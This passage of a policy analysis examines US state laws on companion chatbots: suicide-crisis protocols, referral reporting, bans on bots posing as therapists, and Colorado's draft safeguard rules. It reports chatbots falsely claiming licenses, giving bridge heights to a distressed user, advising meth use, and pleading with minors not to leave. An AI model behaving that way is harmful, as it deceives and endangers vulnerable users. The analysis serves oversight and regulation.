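If the user replies that they have already called 988 and still want to die, a provider could arguably comply with most of the laws by sending the number again. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require it to do more.

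In Oregon, if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral, the provider must use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide how the bot intervenes further. One possible intervention is a safety plan, a short written list of the person's warning signs, ways of coping, people to contact and steps to make their surroundings safer.

Stanley and colleagues (2018), in *Comparison of the Safety Planning Intervention With Follow-up vs Usual Care*, followed 1,640 patients who came to veterans' hospitals in a suicidal crisis. About 3% of those who made a safety plan and received follow-up calls showed suicidal behavior in the next six months, compared with about 5% of those who received usual care. Trained staff made the plans and the calls, and the researchers compared hospitals without assigning patients at random, so the result doesn't show that a bot could do the same. But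 it gives Oregon's providers a better starting point than repeating a phone number.

Colorado requires escalation for "repeated or severe crisis indicators." The Colorado Department of Law's August draft defined these as signs of risk that either recur throughout a user's interactions or reach a heightened level on an evidence-based measure. A user who mentions self-harm in passing every week could meet this definition without describing an emergency. A provider that examines each conversation separately would miss the pattern.

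Hawaii requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts, while Oregon's rule is about the response. A provider in Hawaii could therefore use a well-tested measure and then send a stock message. In Oregon, a provider could detect risk crudely as long as its further intervention followed good clinical practice.

Connecticut, California and Colorado also refer to clinical practice, although Tobey and colleagues named only Oregon and Hawaii. California's SB 243 requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation, and Colorado's draft rules define the term because it appears in section 6-1-1708(6)(d) of that state's statute. A company that relied on their comparison might limit its clinical review to two states when at least five expect one.

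The August draft would accept a method only if researchers had tested it for reliability, validity, sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of people at risk whom the method identifies, and specificity is the share of people not at risk whom it does not flag. The draft's examples include the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, the Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ), and the ninth item of a common depression questionnaire, which covers thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting oneself.

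All of these depend on a person answering questions. They weren't built to scan chats on other subjects for signs of despair, and their good test results don't apply to software that does. A provider could have its bot ask a user the questions once the software flags a possible risk, or have clinicians apply the same criteria to a sample of transcripts.

A few states extend the protocol to other dangers. Washington requires providers to try to identify eating disorders as a sign of self-harm. Tobey and colleagues report that other laws cover severe emotional crises or violence against others, but they don't name the states. A suicide hotline may be of little use to a user who has an eating disorder but no thoughts of suicide, and it doesn't protect someone whom a user threatens to attack.

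### What providers must report

California requires providers to report each year to its Office of Suicide Prevention. The report must give the number of crisis referrals their bots issued in the previous calendar year and describe the protocols behind them, and the office publishes the data. The first report is due on 1 July 2027 and covers 2026, so providers should have been counting referrals since January 2026.

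Oregon requires providers to report to the Oregon Health Authority. Washington instead requires them to publish the previous year's number of crisis referrals on their websites, next to the details of their protocols. Hawaii's annual reports, which start in 2028, also cover crisis referrals. Colorado's reports, which go to the attorney general, may be more informative than any of these.

Colorado's statute requires providers to report a referral count and their protocols for responding to users at risk and for preventing harmful output. It also lets the attorney general demand further metrics on how well the safeguards work. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* notes that the statute doesn't define those metrics, and cites the report's content as a reason for writing rules that the legislature hadn't required. According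 to BillTrack50, the attorney general's office will post the data publicly.

Rule 13 of the August draft set out the contents, though its number and wording may differ in the adopted rules.

The draft would require two figures to help interpret the referral count. One is the total number of conversations in the same period, which serves as a denominator. The other is "referral accuracy," the share of referrals that went to users who had expressed suicidal thoughts or shown a risk of self-harm, as judged by an evidence-based method.

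Providers would also have to describe their protocols in enough detail for the department to evaluate them. The draft's examples include:

- the point at which a conversation goes to a human reviewer
- the criteria for contacting emergency services or the police
- any case in which the software detects a risk but offers no help, and why
- how the software handles indirect hints and risk that builds up over many conversations
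- how it tells a real risk from a figure of speech

Another part covers the safeguards against harmful replies, such as filters and extra training, and what the provider does when users try to get around them. The provider would have to explain how it tests all of this after product updates, and report its own effectiveness metrics and how they changed over time.

Rule 13 would also require providers to report data on matters other than suicide, including the breakdown of their users by age group and how many users they first classified as adults and later found to be minors, or the reverse. When someone reported that a user was a minor, the provider would have to record the outcome and how long the decision took. Providers would also count the cases in which a minor received sexual content, separating those reported by outsiders from those they found themselves.

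To limit the work, the draft let a company submit a report written for another state, or internal documents, if they were similar enough, with an appendix for anything missing. A company that files in California, for example, could reuse its referral count and add the denominator and the accuracy figure. But the department could demand records or a demonstration to verify any part of the report, and the company would have 30 days to comply. Crenshaw complained on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the department had never published an estimate of what its rules would cost businesses.

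The draft mistakenly set a deadline of 1 July 2027 for a first report "covering calendar year 2027," when half the year would remain. The next report, due in July 2028, would cover 2027 again. The department may have wanted a half-year report first, but the draft didn't explain how to write one.

### Why a referral count misleads

Suppose a companion app has 1,000,000 conversations in a year, and 1,000 of them involve a real risk of suicide or self-harm. If its detector flags 95% of those 1,000 and 2% of the other 999,000, the app makes 950 correct referrals and 19,980 mistaken ones. Only about 4.5% of its referrals are correct.

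In California, the app would report 20,930 referrals. A reader might mistake this for the number of people in danger, but it is about twenty times that number. The figure could rise the next year because the app gained users, the same troubled users came back more often, or an engineer made the detector more sensitive. It could fall because fewer users were in danger or because the detector had broken.

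Colorado's denominator would help account for growth in the number of users, and its accuracy figure would reveal mistaken referrals. But accuracy alone can also mislead, as the table shows. All four rows use the same million conversations. The third shows the result if a follow-up question confirms 95% of the real cases and clears 95% of the mistaken ones. The fourth applies the error rates that Horowitz and colleagues found for the ASQ in a 2012 study of 524 young people in emergency departments.

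| Method | Correct referrals | Mistaken referrals | Share accurate | Real cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector in the example | 950 | 19,980 | 4.5% | 50 |
| Detector that flags only blatant statements (catches 50%, wrongly flags 0.01%) | 500 | 100 | 83% | 500 |
| Detector in the example, then a follow-up question | 903 | 999 | 47% | 97 |
| ASQ error rates applied to every conversation | 969 | 123,876 | 0.8% | 31 |

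The detector that flags only blatant statements has by far the best accuracy of the four, but misses half of the people at risk. If Colorado published accuracy figures without the number of missed cases, a company could improve its score by referring fewer people. The August draft required providers to explain how they find and measure failures to detect risk, but set no standard figure for those failures.

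Missed cases are harder to measure than the accuracy of flags. To estimate accuracy, a company could have clinicians read 500 of the 20,930 flagged conversations, where they would find about 23 real cases. To estimate misses, they would have to search the other 979,070 conversations for 50 people, and a random sample of 10,000 would most likely contain none of them. Reading that many private conversations would also be a serious intrusion.

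The ASQ row shows that a validated method may not be accurate in a companion app. Many of the patients in the hospital study were at risk, so a positive answer was strong evidence of risk. Among a million ordinary conversations, the same error rates would produce more than 120 mistaken referrals for every correct one. The app would do better to ask the questions only of users its detector has already flagged.

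The harm done by mistaken referrals depends on what a referral does. If it adds one line with the 988 number under a reply and the conversation continues, 19,980 mistakes seem acceptable for the sake of reaching 950 people. They would do far too much harm if each referral ended the chat or sent the police to someone's door. A sensible protocol therefore requires much stronger evidence for stronger steps.

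### How often users show signs of risk, and how bots respond

OpenAI's figures suggest that the rate in this example is realistic. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI claimed 800 million weekly users at the time, so this is about 1.2 million people a week. The company also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

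The two percentages measure different things, so a state that received one from OpenAI and the other from a competitor couldn't compare them. Colorado's draft would require every provider to count conversations, but a company that starts a new conversation every day would still report a lower rate than one that keeps each user in a single ongoing conversation.

OpenAI published the figures to show an improvement. A new version of its GPT-5 model behaved as the company wanted in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. But the clinicians OpenAI asked to judge whether responses were desirable agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. A state that collects accuracy figures will have the same problem, because clinicians may well disagree on which users were really at risk.

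Outside researchers have found that chatbots handle very high-risk and very low-risk questions about suicide better than those in between. *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* (McBain et al., 2025) tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on 30 questions, 100 times each. Clinicians had rated how risky it would be to answer each question. None of the chatbots directly answered the questions in the highest-risk category, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered those in the lowest. But the chatbots didn't meaningfully distinguish among the intermediate risk levels.

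Companion bots did much worse than general assistants in *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (2025). Brewster and colleagues presented 25 chatbots with three imaginary teenagers facing emergencies, one of whom was suicidal. General assistants responded appropriately 83% of the time, and companion bots 22%. General assistants referred the teenager to help in 73% of cases, and companion bots in 11%. These results cover all three emergencies, not just suicide, but they support the legislators' decision to start with companion products.

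Apps that promise mental health support weren't reliably better. Pichowicz and colleagues, also in 2025, sent 29 chatbots a series of messages describing a growing risk of suicide. None met the researchers' full criteria for an adequate response, and 48% failed even a relaxed version. The chatbots often failed to give the right emergency number, which is about the simplest thing a crisis protocol can require.

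Detection can also fail for reasons unrelated to what the user says about suicide. In early 2026, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for medical questions. Its crisis banner appeared more reliably when imaginary patients had no specific method in mind than when they did, although a specific method usually suggests greater danger. In one case, the banner appeared every time, but when the researchers added normal lab results to the same description, it appeared in none of 16 attempts. OpenAI replied that the study didn't reflect how people normally use the product, and that the company kept updating the model.

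Companies have released several generations of models since most of these tests, so the exact failure rates are out of date. The vanishing banner is still a useful warning for providers, because a detector that catches every phrase on a test list can miss one of them when it comes with other information.

### Long conversations

Most of these tests used short exchanges, but people talk to companion bots for months. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could weaken as a conversation grew longer. It wrote that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentioned suicide, but after many more messages give an answer that broke OpenAI's rules.

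*Protecting the well-being of our users*, published by Anthropic in December 2025, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that involved a clear risk, and 86% of the time in test conversations with several turns. The older Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2% of the single messages but only 56% of the time in the longer conversations. Testing with single messages alone would have made the two models look almost equally safe.

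In November 2025, Common Sense Media and Stanford's Brainstorm lab similarly found that, with teenagers, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI often handled explicit statements well but missed warning signs scattered through a longer chat, such as changes in sleep or eating. They advised teenagers not to use any of the four for mental health support.

These findings support Colorado's approach over a simple duty to detect and refer. The August draft called for providers to explain how they deal with risk that develops over repeated interactions. In a state without such a requirement, a provider could design its protocol around single messages, where its bot will appear to perform best.

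### Do referrals lead people to seek help?

Many people who get a referral don't plan to use it. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) studied users of Koko, a mental health app, whom the app's software had classified as in crisis based on their posts. Only 22% said they were very likely to use the services the app suggested. The most common reasons for not using them were that they "just want to chat" and that their thoughts were too intense.

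The researchers then tried to improve this by randomly assigning some users to a short automated exchange that asked what was holding them back and answered the concern, for example by explaining what happens on a call. Among users who replied to a follow-up survey some hours later, those who had the exchange were 23% more likely to have used a crisis service. Fewer than half replied, so the true effect could be smaller. A bot can carry out this extra step at little expense, and none of the laws prevents it.

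Crisis lines seem to help people who call. *An Evaluation of Crisis Hotline Outcomes* (Gould et al., 2007) assessed 1,085 suicidal callers at the start and end of their calls, and found that their intent to die, hopelessness and psychological pain fell. The study had no comparison group, because researchers can't ethically turn away half of the callers, so it couldn't rule out that some callers would have calmed down anyway.

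A count of referrals under the companion bot laws is therefore a poor measure of how many people got help. If the 950 people correctly referred in the example behaved like Koko's users, only about 209 would say they were very likely to follow up. A provider could measure whether users tap the phone number they are given, and Colorado could ask for that as one of its additional metrics, though Rule 13 of the August draft didn't include it.

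### What clinicians object to

Bradley Stein, a child psychiatrist who worked on the study of 30 questions, told The New York Times in August 2025 that chatbots could be very good at helping children work through problems, but were "really stupid" at recognizing when to pass a child to someone with more expertise. All the laws require detection, but they can't ensure that it works well.

Another objection is that a stock referral can feel like rejection. Someone who has admitted to wanting to die gets a phone number and a change of subject, and the Koko results suggest that many such people wanted someone to talk to. The laws don't require the bot to stop there. It can give the number, ask whether the user is safe, and keep talking while encouraging them to call. But a cautious company may prefer to end the conversation, because any further reply could be harmful.

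Experts have also long disagreed about measuring suicide risk at all. Franklin and colleagues (2017) reviewed 365 studies from the previous 50 years and found that known risk factors predicted suicidal thoughts and behavior only slightly better than chance. Since 2022, NICE, which advises England's health service, has told clinicians in its self-harm guideline not to use scales to predict suicide or to sort patients into low, medium and high risk. Colorado's draft partly takes the opposite approach, tying escalation to a "heightened level of risk" on a validated measure and calling for providers to define any risk levels they use.

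The best reply is that a crisis protocol has to detect that someone is talking about suicide now and get them to a person who can help, which doesn't require predicting who will die. American hospitals use questionnaires like the ASQ for this purpose, and since 2019 their main accrediting body has required validated screening for patients treated for behavioral health problems. The English guideline's objection is stronger if a provider uses a low score as a reason to do nothing.

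Escalation could discourage users from disclosing suicidal thoughts. Blanchard and Farber (2020) asked 66 therapy clients why they had hidden such thoughts from their therapists, and about 70% said they feared being hospitalized against their will. Users who suspect that a bot will call the police might hide these thoughts from it too, and the protocol would then fail to detect them.

When OpenAI's system detects that a teenager with a linked parent account may be in danger, trained staff review the case before the company alerts the parents. OpenAI has done this since September 2025. The review should prevent many false alarms, but it won't reassure a teenager who is afraid of their parents. In the months before a state has seen any reports, the company alone decides how much evidence justifies an alert.

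## May a chatbot present itself as a therapist, doctor or lawyer?

A crisis referral is less likely to work if the user thinks the bot is a therapist. Many states therefore restrict what a bot may claim about its qualifications, and some also restrict the care it may offer. Summaries of these laws often conflate three different rules.

The mildest rule bars a bot from claiming to be a licensed professional. A broader one also bars wording that presents the bot's answers as equivalent to a professional's. An app that promised "the same care as a psychologist for $9 a month" would break that rule even without mentioning a license. The strictest rule bars companies from offering the service unless a licensed human provides it, even if they advertise it honestly.

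### Which of the twelve laws restrict professional claims

Tobey and colleagues attribute such restrictions to "several" of the twelve laws but name only Colorado and Connecticut. The Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska laws each include one. Georgia and Hawaii are worth checking because Transformer found that their bills shared a structure with those of Colorado, Idaho and Nebraska. New York's 2025 law has none.

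Since January 2026, California's AB 489, a separate law from SB 243, has barred chatbots from implying that they hold a health care license, according to Wiley Rein's guide, *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*. The guide mentions no comparable clause in the companion bot laws of Oregon or Washington.

The clauses in Idaho and Nebraska are nearly identical, and both are narrow. Under the Idaho Legislature's *Conversational AI Safety Act* (2026), a provider may not "knowingly and intentionally cause or program" a bot to make statements that "explicitly" indicate that the service is designed to provide professional mental or behavioral health care. The Nebraska Legislature used the same quoted words. In both states, a provider doesn't break the rule if its bot merely sounds like a therapist.

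Iowa's clause, in the Iowa General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Services*, covers statements that would lead a reasonable individual to believe that the bot is designed to provide psychology or behavioral health services that require a state license, even if they don't say so explicitly. A bot that talked about "our sessions" and "your treatment plan" could meet that test without naming a profession. But Iowa's clause, too, covers only statements that the provider knowingly and intentionally causes.

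The lawyers describe these laws as bans on "programming or permitting" such claims. The word "permitting" is wrong for Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, which matters for platforms like Character.AI, where users write many of the characters. If a user in Omaha creates a "licensed trauma therapist" and the company does nothing, the company has permitted the claim but can argue that it didn't program the character to make it. That defense would be weaker if someone reported the character and the company kept promoting it.

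### Colorado's four professions and Rule 12

Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act prohibits stating that a bot's output is provided by, endorsed by or equivalent to the services of a health care professional, legal professional, mental health professional or qualified dietitian. According to the August draft rules of the Colorado Department of Law, the prohibition applies to any "term, letter, or phrase" in the bot's advertising, interface or outputs. "Letter" presumably covers credentials, such as an "MD" after a character's name.

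The Act therefore restricts claims of equivalence as well as claims to a license. The Colorado General Assembly's final fiscal note (2026) mentions only the ban on representing a bot as a licensed professional, so a company that relied on it would miss the restriction on claims of equivalence. National Law Review's *What Colorado’s proposed AI rules demand of the model behind your loan* (2026) overstates the rule's scope when it warns about bots that sound like a financial counselor or compliance officer, since neither is among the four occupations the rule covers.

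Rule 12 of the August draft, which the adopted rules may have changed, lists three factors the department would consider in judging a violation. One is whether the provider had controls to prevent chatbot profile names that include "therapy", "therapist", "psychologist", "doctor", "lawyer", "dietitian" or similar words and abbreviations. This factor covers such a name only if it is likely to make a reasonable user believe that a professional provides or endorses the service, or that the service is equivalent to a professional's.

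A character called "Dr. Elena, Anxiety Specialist" would fail that test, but a cartoon villain called "Doctor Chaos" would pass. A filter that blocks the word "doctor" can't distinguish between them, so a provider would probably need a person or a second model to review the names it catches.

The department would also look at the provider's controls over what the bot writes and at how the company promotes it. A careful name filter would do little to protect a company whose bot, named "Elena", told users it had a degree in clinical psychology. Because the draft's test is whether controls are "reasonably designed", a single false claim by a well-tested bot would not necessarily put its provider in breach. A company that simply let users create therapist characters would have a weak defense, unlike in Nebraska.

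### A second Colorado law

Colorado has another law on the subject, not among the eight mental health laws that Tobey and colleagues name. *House Bill 26-1195*, in force since August 2026, mostly regulates how therapists use AI, but one section applies to any person. It bars advertising, interfaces and outputs that indicate or imply that a professional provides or endorses an AI system's output, or that the output is equivalent to a psychotherapist's services. It also bars representing that the system provides psychotherapy.

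The same section bars a company from describing a user's data as confidential in a way that suggests the protection a therapist's client has. A bot that told a user "everything you say here stays between us" could break this rule without calling itself a therapist.

House Bill 26-1195 exempts self-help tools, including journaling, coaching and breathing exercises, if they do not diagnose or treat mental health disorders and they clearly disclose that they are no substitute for clinical care. Another exemption covers products that the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorized to deliver behavioral health interventions, but it carries the same two conditions. A therapy bot with FDA clearance to treat depression would therefore not qualify, because it treats a mental health disorder. Its maker could still sell it in Colorado but couldn't advertise it as psychotherapy.

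### Connecticut's clause on mental health services

According to the lawyers, Connecticut's law has a unique clause that bars a company from offering a companion bot to a minor if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot is capable of "offering mental health services". They mention tightly defined exceptions but don't list them in the September analysis. Almost any general assistant can talk a 15-year-old through a panic attack, so under such a ban its provider would have to qualify for an exception or keep minors out.

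But the clause depends on the "capable of" test, which Connecticut never enacted. Under the final Act's "industry standards" test, a provider would not automatically break the law by offering a bot that could give a teenager coping advice, even if the Act listed mental health services among the harms.

### Eight laws on mental health bots

The lawyers list separate mental health laws in Nevada, Utah, Illinois, Delaware, Maine, Tennessee, Rhode Island and Vermont. They describe all eight as limited to bots that are designed for mental health care or represent themselves as capable of it. A general companion bot may therefore fall outside these laws until it or its advertising mentions therapy.

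Illinois, Maine and Nevada restrict the mental health service itself. Maine's law bars anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public unless a licensed professional delivers it, according to Hooper Lundy's *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health*. Nevada bars AI providers from offering bots built to deliver mental or behavioral health care, and from claiming or implying that a bot can provide it. Quartz (2026) reports that Nevada's law also applies to public schools.

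Tennessee prohibits companies from advertising or representing that an AI system is, or can act as, a qualified mental health professional. Vermont also restricts advertising and marketing, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Joins Other State AI Leaders in Regulating the Use of AI*.

Illinois is the clearest example of the strict model. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, forbids companies to advertise or offer AI therapy without a licensed professional's involvement. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and records but not for therapeutic decisions or for communicating directly with clients, as Griesser (2025) reported for CNN in *Your AI therapist might be illegal soon. Here's why*. A violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. The law does not cover pastoral counseling, peer support or apps sold purely as self-help,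 so whether it applies to an app depends largely on how the app is marketed.

Utah's HB 452, in force since May 2025, allows a company to offer a mental health chatbot if the bot discloses that it is AI before the user gains access, again when a user returns after more than a week, and whenever the user asks. If the bot promotes a product, it must identify the promotion as an advertisement and disclose any sponsorship, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Utah Law Aims to Regulate AI Mental Health Chatbots*. The bot may still recommend a licensed professional.

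KUER's *Utah's AI office laid out mental health best practices* (2025) reports that companies must also involve therapists in developing the bot and ensure that it poses no greater risk to the user than a human therapist would. Under the statute, these are conditions for a legal defense. A company that adopts a policy meeting them, files it with the state and follows it can use that policy to defend itself against a charge of unlicensed practice. This provision gives companies a reason to involve therapists but doesn't require them to.

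### Three replies to an anxious user

Suppose a user tells a bot that her heart is racing and she can't sleep before a job interview. The bot might suggest breathing in for four seconds and out for six, begin its reply with "As your therapist, I suggest", or tell her that she probably has generalized anxiety disorder. The table gives the likely result under each law, and no court has tested the uncertain entries.

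| Law | Breathing exercise | "As your therapist, I suggest" | Suggested diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska | Allowed | Banned only if the company knowingly programmed it | Probably allowed |
| Colorado, Chatbot Safety Act | Allowed | Restricted | Depends on whether a reasonable user would think it equivalent to a professional's |
| Colorado, House Bill 26-1195 | Exempt for a self-help tool with the required notice | Banned | Banned if it implies equivalence; the tool also risks its exemption |
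| Illinois | Allowed as self-help | Probably banned | Probably banned in an app sold as therapy; unclear for a general assistant |
| Utah | Allowed | Unclear, even with an AI notice | Allowed in a mental health chatbot with the required notices |

The rules on claims work best against the reply that begins "As your therapist," although the advice that follows may be sensible. They often don't cover the diagnosis, which could do more harm. A user with a thyroid problem might accept a bot's explanation that her racing heart is anxiety and never see a doctor, whether or not the bot had claimed a license.

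A ban on the service addresses the diagnosis more directly, but it also makes the harmless first reply riskier for the company. If an Illinois app offers breathing exercises every night, remembers what frightened the user last week and adjusts its advice, its maker may struggle to tell whether it is providing self-help or therapy.

### Action against bots that posed as clinicians

States didn't need the new laws to act. In August 2025 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, opened an investigation into Meta's AI Studio and Character.AI for "misleadingly marketing themselves as mental health tools." According to National Law Review, state attorneys general used existing consumer protection statutes in 2026 to bring the first actions over chatbots that had posed as licensed clinicians.

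In June 2025, the Consumer Federation of America and other groups had asked the states and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate both companies. In one of the federation's tests, a character it had set up as unlicensed still claimed to hold a license in North Carolina. Nobody had programmed the character to make that claim, so the clauses in Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska would probably not cover it.

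The best precedent for lawyers is the FTC's federal case against DoNotPay, which advertised its chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot's output matched a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, and an order the FTC made final in early 2025 bars it from claiming, without evidence, that its service performs like a real lawyer. Colorado's rule, as the August draft quotes it, has no exception for companies with such evidence.

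### Do therapy bots help?

The case for a ban rests partly on tests in which chatbots gave unsafe answers. Griesser describes a 2025 test in which researchers told chatbots they had just lost their jobs, then asked which New York bridges were taller than 25 meters. Both general assistants and therapy bots gave bridge heights. In another study, a chatbot advised a fictional recovering addict to take a "small hit of meth" to get through the week. Nick Haber of Stanford, the bridge study's senior author, said these models learn to give pleasing answers, whereas a therapist sometimes has to push back.

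Bots built and tested for therapy have done better. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz and colleagues studied 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders, assigning them either to use a bot called Therabot for four weeks or to join a waiting list. Among Therabot users, depression symptoms fell by an average of 51% in those with depression, and anxiety symptoms fell by an average of 31% in those with anxiety. Both groups improved significantly more than the people on the waiting list.

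A waiting list is easy to outperform, because people who get any attention tend to improve more than people who get none. The researchers also read the transcripts and stepped in more than two dozen times, when a participant seemed to be at risk or the bot had given a bad answer. The trial therefore supports only the use of supervised bots. Illinois appears to prohibit even those, because its law bars therapists from using AI to communicate directly with clients.

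An older trial used a slightly harder comparison. Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017) gave 70 young adults either Woebot, a bot whose replies people had written in advance, or an e-book on depression. After two weeks, depression had fallen in the Woebot group but not in the e-book group, while anxiety had fallen in both. Darcy had founded the company that made Woebot.

These results suggest that a ban on the service could deprive some users of help, especially those who can't afford a therapist or face a long wait. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that Ash, an app built for therapy, had stopped serving people in Illinois. Those users could still open ChatGPT, which isn't offered as therapy and so more easily avoids the ban. The law may therefore have led them to use a general chatbot instead of one built for therapy.

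Rules on claims take much less away from users. Earkick, another mental health app, responded to the new laws by changing its description from an "empathetic AI counselor" to a "chatbot for self care", the Associated Press found. Users could still use the app without the misleading label, but the change didn't make the bot's advice safer.

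## What counts as "reasonable measures" under Colorado's rules?

Most duties toward minors require a provider to take reasonable measures, but the statutes barely define "reasonable". A provider has to decide how many tests to run and how fast to fix a fault without knowing whether an attorney general will think it did enough.

Colorado's Department of Law gives guidance on what counts as "reasonable measures" in Rules 11.3 and 11.4 of the draft it published on 11 August 2026. Tobey and colleagues found no comparable guidance in the other eleven states, and they suggested that regulators and courts elsewhere could come to rely on Colorado's.

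### Two standards for two kinds of harm

To protect minors, the Chatbot Safety Act requires a provider to take "technically feasible measures" against explicit sexual content and "reasonable measures" against responses that simulate emotional dependence or isolation from real-world supports. Rule 11.3 covers the sexual content, and Rule 11.4 covers the emotional dependence.

"Technically feasible" may be the stricter standard. In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan*, a 1981 case about cotton dust in mills, the US Supreme Court interpreted "feasible" in a workplace safety law as "capable of being done" and held that the law didn't require regulators to weigh costs against benefits. Under a "reasonable" standard, a company can usually weigh them. A filter that cost a small app half its revenue could therefore be technically feasible without being reasonable. No court has interpreted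 Colorado's statute yet, but this distinction would be a natural explanation for why the legislature used two phrases.

The parents who called "technically feasible" a loophole fear that a company will just declare a filter impossible. Rule 11.3 makes that harder, because the department would look for records showing that the company tested the measure, considered alternatives and found that it could do no more.

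### The factors in the August draft

Tobey and colleagues summarize the two rules together, but the lists differ. The table compares them using the Colorado Department of Law's draft text.

| What the department would consider | Sexual content (11.3) | Emotional dependence (11.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether others in the industry already use comparable safeguards | Yes | Not listed |
| Whether technology on the market could substantially reduce the risk | Yes | Not listed |
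| Whether other safeguards could help, including not deploying the service | Yes | Not listed |
| Whether new technology calls for another look at what is feasible | Yes | Not listed |
| Periodic tests with realistic scenarios involving minors | Yes | Yes, with six behaviors to test for |
| Whether safeguards still work after model updates and new features | Yes | Yes |
| Effective monitoring, including acting on user reports | Yes | Yes |
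| Prompt repair of weaknesses | Yes | Yes |
| Documentation of tests, failures and alternatives | Yes | Not listed |

Both lists are open-ended, so the department could also consider factors that the draft doesn't name. A provider has good reason to keep its test records on emotional dependence, even though only Rule 11.3 mentions documentation, because without them it would struggle to prove that it had tested anything.

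The first two factors stop a provider from judging feasibility by its own abilities alone. If three competing apps block explicit role-play on teenagers' accounts, a fourth can't easily claim that doing so is infeasible. The same is true if any company can buy a filter that does this. Because new technology is also a factor, a company that concluded in 2027 that it couldn't reliably screen voice calls might have to reconsider in 2028.

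For emotional dependence, the draft describes what the tests should look for. A provider would check whether its safeguards stop the bot from:

- suggesting that it is human
- claiming to be in a romantic relationship between a minor and an adult
- encouraging a minor to withdraw from parents or other trusted adults, or to put the bot ahead of them
- asking a minor to keep their conversations secret
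- presenting itself as the child's main relationship, or as uniquely able to understand the child
- using loneliness, guilt or distress to keep the minor talking

A company can test some of these in one exchange, for example by saying goodbye and reading the reply. But a bot might present itself as a child's closest friend only after weeks of conversation, so a "realistic" scenario would probably have to include a long history. The item on romance describes a relationship between a minor and an adult, so it doesn't cover a bot that plays a 15-year-old boyfriend. The department could still object to that character because the list only gives examples.

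The monitoring factor in draft Rule 11.4 uses the word "stimulates" where the statute refers to a response that "simulates" emotional dependence, which may be a typing error. "Stimulates" would also cover a bot that makes a child emotionally dependent on it, but if the word is an error, a company could fairly object to the department enforcing it.

Neither list mentions a provider's size or what a safeguard costs. The draft's rule on age checks mentions both, so the department evidently could have included them here. A two-person startup could still argue under Rule 11.4 that a safeguard costs too much, because the statute uses the word "reasonable". That argument would be weaker under Rule 11.3.

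### When not deploying is a safeguard

The third factor of Rule 11.3 contains the most demanding language in either rule. If a provider's preferred solution is unavailable, the department would ask whether an alternative could meaningfully reduce the risk. Examples include substantially altering the service or "choosing not to deploy" it.

Read literally, this would leave companies almost no defense. A company can always prevent all explicit content by not releasing the product, so a feasible measure always exists. This reading would come close to banning minors from any bot that could ever produce such content. But a company could argue that the statute requires measures to make a chatbot safer, and that not offering one isn't such a measure.

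The rest of the rule supports a milder reading. Its last factor is whether a provider has documented that further safeguards were not technically feasible. No provider could document that if withdrawing the product always counted as a feasible safeguard. The department more likely meant that a company can't release a bot with a serious known fault and then argue that no filter could fix it.

Not deploying can also be a much smaller step than closing the company. A provider could keep image generation off minors' accounts, delay a new model until it passes the tests, or offer the bot only to adults. The draft refers to the service as a whole and doesn't mention these partial steps, but "substantially altering" the service seems to include them.

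### A safeguard that fails after an update

Suppose that in January 2027 a company tests how its companion bot responds when a teenager says goodbye. Testers posing as 14-year-olds end 1,000 conversations, and in two of them the bot pleads with the tester to stay. On 3 March the company switches to a newer model. The safeguard against pleading works less well with this model, and the bot now pleads in about 20 of every 1,000 goodbyes.

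The January result helps the company show that it tests its safeguards. It does little to excuse the failure in March, because one factor under Rule 11.4 is whether safeguards remained effective after an update. But one failed safeguard doesn't automatically mean the company broke the law, and the department would look at what the company did next.

If the company ran 300 test goodbyes before releasing the new model, it would expect about six failures. If it then held the model back, or released it to adults only, its case would be strong under every factor in the rule. With only 50 tests, it would have about a 36% chance of seeing no failures and releasing the model in good faith. The draft doesn't specify how many tests are enough. A company that ran 50 could defend itself if users' reports alerted it on 10 March and it fixed the bot within days, though the department might ask why it had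 tested so little.

The company would be in serious trouble if it ran no new tests and left the reports unread until May, because it would have failed on retesting, monitoring and repair. The January test might even count against it, since the company clearly knew how to find the fault.

Suppose instead that the fault was sexually explicit replies. Under Rule 11.3, the January result would show that the company had a working safeguard two months earlier, so it could hardly argue that prevention was technically impossible. It would have to explain why it didn't keep the old model on minors' accounts until the new one passed. It might have a good answer if it rents its model from a supplier that had retired the old version. Even then, the department could ask whether the company tried a separate filter or considered suspending minors' access.

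The company's best evidence would be a dated file with the January and March results, the options it considered and the reason it chose one. The file would also give anyone who later sues the company a record of its failures. That is a drawback of the rule, but a company without a file has only its own word as evidence.

The draft doesn't define "periodic" or "promptly", and it sets no acceptable failure rate. Careful lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether a company should test monthly or only twice a year.

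### How the draft became a rule

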